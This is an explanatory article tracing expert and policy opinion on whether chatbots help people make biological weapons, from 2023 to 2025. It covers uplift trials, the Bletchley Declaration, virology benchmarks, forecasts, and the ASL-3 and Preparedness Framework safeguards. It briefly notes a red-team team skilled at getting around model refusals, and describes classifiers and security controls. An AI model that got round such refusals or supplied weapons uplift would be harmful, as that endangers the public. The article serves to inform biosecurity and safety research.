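# AI, biological weapons and red lines: how opinion changed from 2023 to 2025

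## What was feared in 2023, and what did governments agree at Bletchley?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous collections of text, much of it scientific, and answer questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, several of the companies that build them and a number of governments have worried that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, meaning a disease-causing organism or a toxin that people spread to do harm.

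Warnings that AI could help people make biological weapons came in 2023, before anybody had published good evidence. In 2024 researchers ran controlled studies and found that the chatbots of the day gave little or no measurable help. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, still switched on stronger safeguards because they could no longer rule the danger out. Meanwhile, governments were arguing over whether to set common limits on AI, and biological weapons were a recurring example.

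### What stands between a person and a weapon

A would-be attacker faces separate barriers of information, skill, and materials and equipment. Much of the relevant biology is in journals and textbooks that anyone can read, but it is scattered and written for specialists. Laboratory work also depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. Finally, the attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, sometimes from suppliers who check their customers.

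AI may not lower these barriers equally. A chatbot produces text, so it can probably help most with gathering and explaining information. It may help somewhat with skill, for instance by suggesting why an experiment failed, though reading alone doesn't make anyone competent at laboratory work. It can help least with materials. For this reason, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain, including skills, materials and laboratory facilities, and not only the biological information a model can provide.

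The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard it is to say which barrier to biological weapons matters most. In 1993 the cult tried to produce and release a biological agent in Tokyo. It failed even though it had the right protocols and a virologist with a doctorate, according to the news service Science|Business, which suggests that information is not enough. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, drew a different lesson from the cult's failures in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). On one hypothesis, its lead scientist had misunderstood something basic, and a good tutor might have corrected him.

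### Uplift, thresholds and red lines

Because so much information is already public, the main concern is how much a chatbot adds to it. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. Measuring it requires comparing a group that has the model with one that doesn't. If 10 out of 100 people finish a task with the internet alone, and 12 out of another 100 finish it with the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is two percentage points. With groups of that size, the difference could easily be due to chance, even if the chatbot's answers look alarming.

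Most warnings are about novices, people with little or no specialist training in biology. But Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds AI tools for biological design, told Science|Business that he was thinking of scientists with doctorates who might gain access to fields they did not know, not of high school students.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that a company or government picks in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The logic is "if-then": if a model can do this, then its developer must do that. Experts at a workshop held alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris strongly supported frameworks of this sort, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. (RAND is an American research institute that comes up again below.)

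A red line is a limit that governments agree nobody may cross. Governments might ban a use of AI, such as employing a model to develop a weapon, or they might forbid the release of any system with a given capability, whatever its users intend. For biological weapons, banning that use of AI would add fairly little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already outlaws the weapons themselves. However, the convention has no body to verify compliance. A limit on capability would bind developers before anyone had done anything wrong, but it would need a test of whether a model exceeds the limit. In 2023 governments had not agreed on such a test.

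### The warnings and their evidence

Much of the early debate goes back to a one-hour classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how students and instructors without a scientific background tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" technology can serve good or harmful ends.) They worked in three groups of three or four, each with one computer for the chatbots. Each group could choose from several chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4, which it could ask no more than 25 questions.

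The groups got a list of candidate pathogens, pointers to published protocols, and advice on where to find help if they lacked the skills. From this, Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. They wanted outside experts to test models before release and DNA suppliers to screen every order. They also proposed that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data. Their preliminary estimate was that these made up less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

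The paper describes the exercise as qualitative and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". It also says that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", which it attributes mainly to how little is publicly known about which agents would cause one. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the results apply only to information and planning. The larger problem is that participants could use search engines on their own devices and no group used search engines alone, so there is no way to tell how much they would have found without a chatbot. Two US senators still cited the exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to investigate the risk.

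In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) described six months of work with biosecurity experts. Some steps toward a weapon, Amodei wrote, require knowledge that a person cannot find on Google or in a textbook, and the work examined whether current models could supply it. This was a narrower question than the one at MIT. The models could supply some of the knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". But Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that in two to three years (mid-2025 to mid-2026) AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put safeguards in place. Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

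Amodei based his forecast on growth rates. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model increases two to five times each year, that chip speed doubles every one to two years, and that algorithms become about twice as efficient annually. Together, these multiply his rough measure of a model's power by roughly six to twenty each year. This growth is a good reason to expect better models, but it cannot be used to predict when a model will be able to solve a particular laboratory problem. The testimony contains no measured trend in biological ability that would support such a prediction.

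Outsiders also could not check what Amodei reported about the present. He gave his findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy is defensible where the details might help an attacker, but it meant the public had to rely on the judgment of a company that sells the technology. Anthropic's blog post on the work was rather milder than the headlines. Experts had spent more than 150 hours with the models, and the company judged the extra help the models gave, compared with the internet alone, to be "likely small today" but growing fairly fast.

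RAND published its preliminary report in October. Its researchers had red teams, experts who play attackers, question language models in fictional scenarios. RAND told readers of its newsletter that the models' answers could help in planning an attack, but that it was not yet clear whether they went beyond the harmful information already online. The report's abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, also leaves the operational effect to future research. Gizmodo noted that the researchers had not disclosed which models they used.

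None of the warnings came with results from a comparison group limited to the internet, so nobody could measure uplift. RAND was running such a comparison, in which some teams used only the internet and others used the internet plus a model. It published the results the next year in the final report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

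### The sceptics, and the reply about future models

The most thorough criticism of this evidence came from a pseudonymous blogger, 1a3orn, in the essay *Propaganda or Science*, published around the time of the Bletchley summit. 1a3orn checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper about the dangers of open-source AI, and found that a surprising number led back to the MIT exercise. The essay argues that any such argument needs evidence that people cannot easily get the same information elsewhere, and evidence that lack of information is what holds attackers back. The second condition matters because, if 99.9% of the difficulty lies in something other than information, a chatbot can remove only the remaining 0.1%.

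Both conditions seem right, and the 2023 evidence met neither. But 1a3orn's own claim about the first was hardly better tested. 1a3orn believed that a non-expert could easily find most of the MIT material online, based on "a handful of Google searches" by someone who already knew what to look for. 1a3orn also notes that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded many of the organisations that cited one another. The shared funding is a reason to read their work carefully, but it does not make their conclusions false.

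Others focused on the difficulty of laboratory work. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told Science|Business that the average person lacks the know-how to turn AI-generated designs into anything real, and that it takes years to acquire. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, said in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that people assume new technologies will advance in a straight line and forget the difficulties users face. DailyAI reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, complained that RAND had oversimplified what it takes to make such a weapon. Meta released its models openly, so it had a stake in the answer, as Amodei's employer did. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported that many leaders in the life sciences considered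 the subject a distraction from the more mundane failures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

In December 2023 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI similarly concluded, in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, that the evidence that open models add risk beyond closed models or existing technology "remains quite limited".

Those who had given the warnings replied that they were talking about future models. A second paper from people connected with the MIT exercise, which *Propaganda or Science* quotes at length, conceded that users might find the same facts elsewhere. But it argued that current and especially future models make hard subjects quick to grasp, and that this ease changes what people attempt. Sandbrink had given reasons to expect this. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can combine many sources, pitch an explanation to a beginner, and point out things the user did not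 know to ask about. He called it an open question whether the chatbots of 2023 taught such subjects any better than a search engine.

This argument has force, because anyone who expects AI to speed up drug research has to explain why the same understanding of biology wouldn't help someone with bad intentions. But a claim about future models is hard to refute with tests on present ones, and 1a3orn observed that an author in a world without search engines could have written much the same passage about Google. A better tutor also wouldn't settle whether an attacker could get the necessary materials and hands-on skill. By the end of 2023 the two camps mostly agreed about the chatbots then in use, but they disagreed about how fast the models would improve and whether anyone should act before a study showed harm.

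### The executive order and the Bletchley Declaration

Governments acted on the concern without settling that dispute. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, required an assessment of how AI can increase biological risk, a question on which evidence was missing (Walsh 2024, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*). Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Biosecurity was one of the subjects that both the order and the summit covered, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

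The summit's main product was a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments wrote that they were "especially concerned" by risks from the most capable AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and that these models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They wrote nothing else about biotechnology as a danger and did not use the words "biological weapon".

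Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Having both the United States and China on the list was the diplomatic achievement, and the UK government (2023) emphasised it in its press release. Russia is not on the list. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten companies issued a separate statement on testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

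The declaration contains neither kind of red line. It bans no use of AI and names no capability that would bar a model from release. The governments that backed it resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which might differ with each country's circumstances and laws. They called on developers to test their systems and be open about their plans, but set no penalty for those who did not.

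The closed-door discussions were blunter. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the session on misuse thought that GPT-4 and comparable models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow. The summary gives no evidence for this claim, which goes further than RAND had gone two weeks earlier. The UK published the summaries as chair of the summit, not as government policy.

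Another session discussed the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A developer cannot take published weights back, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, which makes waiting for proof riskier. Participants in the session on company policy said the safety frameworks that some developers had begun to write were "just the baseline" and no substitute for government standards. They also asked for standardised tests from trusted outsiders. Governments discussed thresholds again in Seoul in May 2024.

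## What did the studies find from 2024 on?

In January 2024, RAND published the final report on its red-team trial, which compared attack planning with and without a language model, a comparison the 2023 warnings lacked. Mouton and colleagues had asked teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack on paper. They wrote four scenarios, including one with a doomsday cult as the attackers and one with a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models, labelled A and B. Each of the twelve teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

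Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, less than the 3.0 for a plan that scores 3 on both. This method is sensible because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

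The teams without a model averaged 3.52. Those with model A scored 0.12 higher (p = 0.87), and those with model B scored 0.56 lower (p = 0.25). The experts judged none of the twelve plans good enough to carry out. The best plan scored 5.11, below the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models made no difference. A p-value of 0.87 therefore means that chance alone would often produce a gap of 0.12 or more. It does not mean that model A had an 87% probability of being useless. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With four teams in each group, the trial could also have missed a fairly large effect. For both models together, the difference was a loss of 0.22 points. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the data are consistent with anything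 from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they could detect only differences of about one point or more, and would have needed a sample ten times as large to confirm one of 0.22. Still, the trial makes it very unlikely that these models turned hopeless plans into workable ones.

Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND ran three extra teams, all with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all fifteen. The third was skilled at getting around models' refusals but had no background in biology or operations, and it came first with 5.24. That score is somewhat inflated, because only four experts marked the plan and it skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.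 But according to the chat logs, the team did well mainly by reading the academic literature carefully, and hardly relied on the model. The original twelve teams are too few to isolate the effect of a chatbot if careful reading can change a score this much.

Refusals also affected the result. Model A declined to answer many detailed questions, and the teams using it mostly went back to Google. Because RAND tested the chatbots of summer 2023 with their safeguards on, its study provides little evidence of what the same models would have done without them.

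### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

At the end of the same month, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly instead of refusing, while the students used the ordinary version.

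Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks, and its experts graded the answers without knowing who had used a model. They scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the tasks.

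Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than biologists without it, and the gain for students was 0.25. On completeness the gains were 0.82 and 0.41, though this may be partly because chatbots write long answers. The model did not make people faster or more inventive. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift".

That last finding depended on a choice of method. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one of them will look impressive by luck, so OpenAI demanded stronger evidence from each. It added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. This shows how close the result was, but it doesn't settle the matter in favour of uplift, because researchers who can pick the best of several measures afterwards will often find something. OpenAI also pointed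 out that standard statistical tests are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in a system meant to warn of danger, a missed danger may do much more harm.

OpenAI warned against comparing the biologists with the students, so the study doesn't show that chatbots help experts more than students. The biologists also used a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests.

### Did "no significant difference" mean "no uplift"?

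The RAND and OpenAI studies did not rule out the risk that AI could help people carry out biological attacks, although people often read them that way. RAND encouraged this reading by announcing that attack planning lay beyond the "capability frontier" of existing models. Twelve teams were too few to support that claim, and later in the same report Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". OpenAI's study found small gains for participants who had access to the model. OpenAI suggested that the two studies' results might differ because it had used an unrestricted model, more participants, and individuals rather than teams.

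In early 2024, the most reasonable conclusion was that AI helped little, if at all, with planning an attack, and that planning was probably not the hardest part. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous information people could find without AI. Since bioterrorism has still been rare, they inferred that attackers more likely lacked laboratory access and expertise than information. RAND's figures are consistent with this, as 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years involved a biological weapon. However, neither study tested laboratory work.

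In December 2024 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described research on the subject as at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. This criticism applies equally to the warnings and to the reassuring results.

### What moved opinion in 2025

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments had commissioned after Bletchley, concluded that progress on tests of dangerous knowledge made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". This was the first sign of a change in how people framed the question. The 2024 studies had looked for evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons, and had found little. The reviewers were now asking whether anyone could show that it couldn't, which is much harder. They also noted that much of the key evidence was confidential.

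The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, came out in April. It covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Its designers, mostly from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, chose questions that people could not easily answer with a web search. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on the 322 questions, and all but one of the leading models outscored them. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities.

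The test's format accounts for much of the experts' low score of 22.1%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who later gave the test to novices, explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that each question comes with four to ten statements and that the answer must identify every correct one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Their score therefore doesn't mean that they were wrong about four fifths of virology. Comparing them with o3 is more informative than either score alone, because both faced the same format.

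The result weakened one of the sceptics' main arguments, that tacit knowledge protects us, because models were now outscoring specialists on questions meant to test that knowledge. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) recorded the result in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards on 22 April, while acknowledging that nobody had been harmed. According to the Center for AI Safety, the AI company xAI added safeguards to its systems because of the original paper.

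Even so, answering a question about an experiment is different from doing the experiment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of a later model, says that the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

In June, two researchers at RAND, the institute that ran the reassuring trial of 2024, argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that the danger already existed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) said that earlier assessments were wrong because they were based on the assumption that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, and on tests that overlooked how AI could help people who were already skilled. Against the assumption about tacit knowledge, they cited a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training, and scientists' efforts to document complicated laboratory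 work in writing. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and found their guidance accurate. RAND published the final version in December as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), which concludes that models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons.

The argument about tacit knowledge is serious, since people do learn difficult practical tasks from text. But making explosives is chemistry, not biology, and we can't know from one success how many others tried and failed. The dialogues had no comparison group either. They show that a model can give good instructions to people who know what to ask and can check the answers, but not whether a novice could follow those instructions in a laboratory.

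### What experts thought the risk was

The closest thing to a direct measurement of opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

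Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute worked with SecureBio to check and found that o3 had already done it by April 2025. The experts had said that this result would greatly increase their concern.

If we take the experts' answers literally, their median estimate should have gone to 1.5% as soon as they heard the news. But someone who expected a test to be very hard, and then saw a model pass it early, might instead decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it had seemed. We cannot tell from the survey which of these the experts did, because it recorded their opinions only once.

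They were more optimistic about safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These are educated guesses about an event with few precedents, so the direction of the changes is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

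### Novices at a screen and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether the models' knowledge could be passed on to novices, and got very different results. Zhang and colleagues tested people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without models also took four of the problem sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

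The study had weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, some participants had experience evaluating language models, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. These problems might change the size of the effect but are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It was then the largest public experiment of its kind; earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known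 genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and no teaching beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). But as in 2024, the test was weak, this time because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

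The finer measures were more favourable to the AI models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% (p = 0.059). The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with AI completed each step in 21 cases. Using a statistical model chosen after they saw how few people had finished, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably gave a modest benefit, though it is quite possible that it had no effect. A fourfold effect like the one found in computer-based work looks very unlikely for those models and users.

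Forecasters had expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before they saw it. (A "wet lab" is one where people handle biological materials.)

| Share of novices completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
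| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a knowledge test, but this time they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

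These forecasters gave a median starting estimate of 0.3% after o3 had matched the virologists. This was the same as the earlier experts' baseline and far below 1.5%. It hints that the forecasters did not treat the test result as a fivefold increase in danger, though the two groups were different and the definitions of an outbreak varied slightly. The forecasters did say that their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without.

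### Why the results point in different directions

In a knowledge test, an expert has already noticed the problem, worked out which details matter and described them in the right terms. Novices using a model have to do all this themselves and also recognise bad answers. They missed some of the benefit even on tasks done at a computer, where Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them.

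Text is also a poor way to teach some skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

The results did not, however, fully support the sceptics on tacit knowledge. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the novices did it using only the internet, which rather supports Brent and McKelvey. The participants struggled more with a task that required choosing the right genetic sequences and materials, where the models often gave them wrong answers.

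In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that incorrect advice was frequent, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held people back. Better models won't do much to fix a lack of hands-on skill, but they can make fewer mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of the advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. The novices in the trial did not use the newer models.

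## Why did Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger?

The results of the large laboratory trial did not come out until February 2026. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to release new models that did better than their predecessors on some biological tests, though no test had shown that a novice could make a weapon with them. The companies responded to this inconclusive evidence largely by following rules they had written themselves.

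### The rules and the burden of proof

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments about catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy matches capability thresholds with increasingly strict safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 every Claude model ran under level 2 (ASL-2), which included training it to refuse dangerous requests. One trigger for ASL-3 is a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

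A model can trigger ASL-3 without reaching the threshold, because Anthropic must also apply the stronger protections if it has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. This approach dates from October 2024. Before then, the company relied on tests specified in advance, but it came to think that such tests could miss new risks or be too strict. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes their replacement as "an affirmative case" that a model is far enough from the threshold.

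Anthropic's rule moved the burden of proof. If safeguards depend on proof of danger, a developer whose tests can't settle whether a model would help a novice releases it without them. Anthropic's rule requires safeguards in that case. This gives the company a reason to test well, because poor tests can't show that a model doesn't need safeguards. However, a company may keep its safeguards on for years without learning whether it needed them.

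OpenAI introduced its equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk to concentrate on "high" and "critical", as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (uplift) in creating known threats. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes this wording and criticizes it as unclear about exactly what capability the threshold covers. As worded, the threshold requires a finding that the model gives this help, so OpenAI's caution in July 2025 came from how it chose to apply the rule.

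Both companies compare their models with the tools available in a fixed year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic. This is sensible because if they compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a large danger without any single release looking alarming.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, called this the first real test of the company's policy. Test results were only part of the reason for applying ASL-3. After releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had resolved to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready early and start finding their faults.

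The most important test was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic described it in the model's system card, a document developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Outside contractors, in groups of 8 to 10, had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with only the internet, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4), and 63% with Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors.

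People with Opus 4 therefore scored 2.53 times as high as people without a model. By Anthropic's own analysis, the risk would stay acceptable up to 2.8 times, and five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgment seems right, given how small the groups were. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on both averages, and if each true average could lie anywhere within its margin, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

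The trial could hardly have shown that a model was dangerous, though. The group with only the internet averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored just four times as high, short of the fivefold difference that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. A low score could still rule out danger, and Anthropic did say that it had concentrated on tests that could do this.

The other results were mixed. In two long virology exercises, the models worked through complex tasks on their own. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and a score above 80% as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. It also compared the models with experts on 33 questions about biological weapons.

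| Test | Level of concern | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with internet only | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First virology exercise | Above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology exercise | Above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

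Opus 4 crossed the upper line in one exercise but did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Specialists from Deloitte who questioned Opus 4 for three days thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. They also found errors in its answers that would have stopped many attackers.

The rule leaves a lot to the company's judgment, as the decision on Sonnet 4 shows. Both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's method called for further evaluation, and the planning trial used an early, probably less capable version. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. The decision may well have been correct, but another company could have interpreted the same scores differently.

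In September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defended the choice. The company presented its planning trial as an update to RAND's, which had found no significant difference with 2023 models. Better models are one likely explanation for the different result, and another is that RAND's teams faced refusals and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic also disclosed a 2024 laboratory trial in which Claude gave no measurable help, though everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many believe. But with eight participants and fairly basic tasks, the trial is weak evidence for either conclusion.

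ASL-3 added protections against misuse and against theft of the model weights. To prevent misuse, separate AI models called classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic focused on blocking extended help with a whole project and did not try to block every commonly available fact. It also pays outsiders to find weaknesses in the system, and it can exempt vetted researchers from some of the blocks. The company put in place more than 100 security controls to prevent theft. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

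### ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Gemini

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web, run programs and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated it as High capability anyway. It explained that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and that several improvements that look minor separately could together bring a model past the threshold.

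The agent did not stand out on most of the tests. On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it scored no higher than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%. It corrected errors in published laboratory procedures better than any other model, but still scored below the median expert. On questions about tacit knowledge, it beat at least 80% of experts with doctorates, and so did every other model OpenAI tested.

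The clearest improvement was in finding and combining scattered publications. The agent answered four of SecureBio's ten very hard questions of this kind, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better the agent was overall. It does show that the agent could do some things o3 could not, and SecureBio thought these would be particularly useful to an attacker.

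OpenAI reported no controlled trial with novices for the agent, which was a serious gap in the evidence because OpenAI's threshold is about novices. Instead, seven biosecurity experts used the agent for three to five hours each and judged whom it would help. They expected it to help graduate students most, along with researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skill and critical judgment, and the agent made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a controlled trial with novices. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 was by then a year and a half old.

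OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse any help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed practical help with high-risk biology, even for good purposes. A classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower model checked whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI could ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It was also building a programme to give vetted biologists fuller answers.

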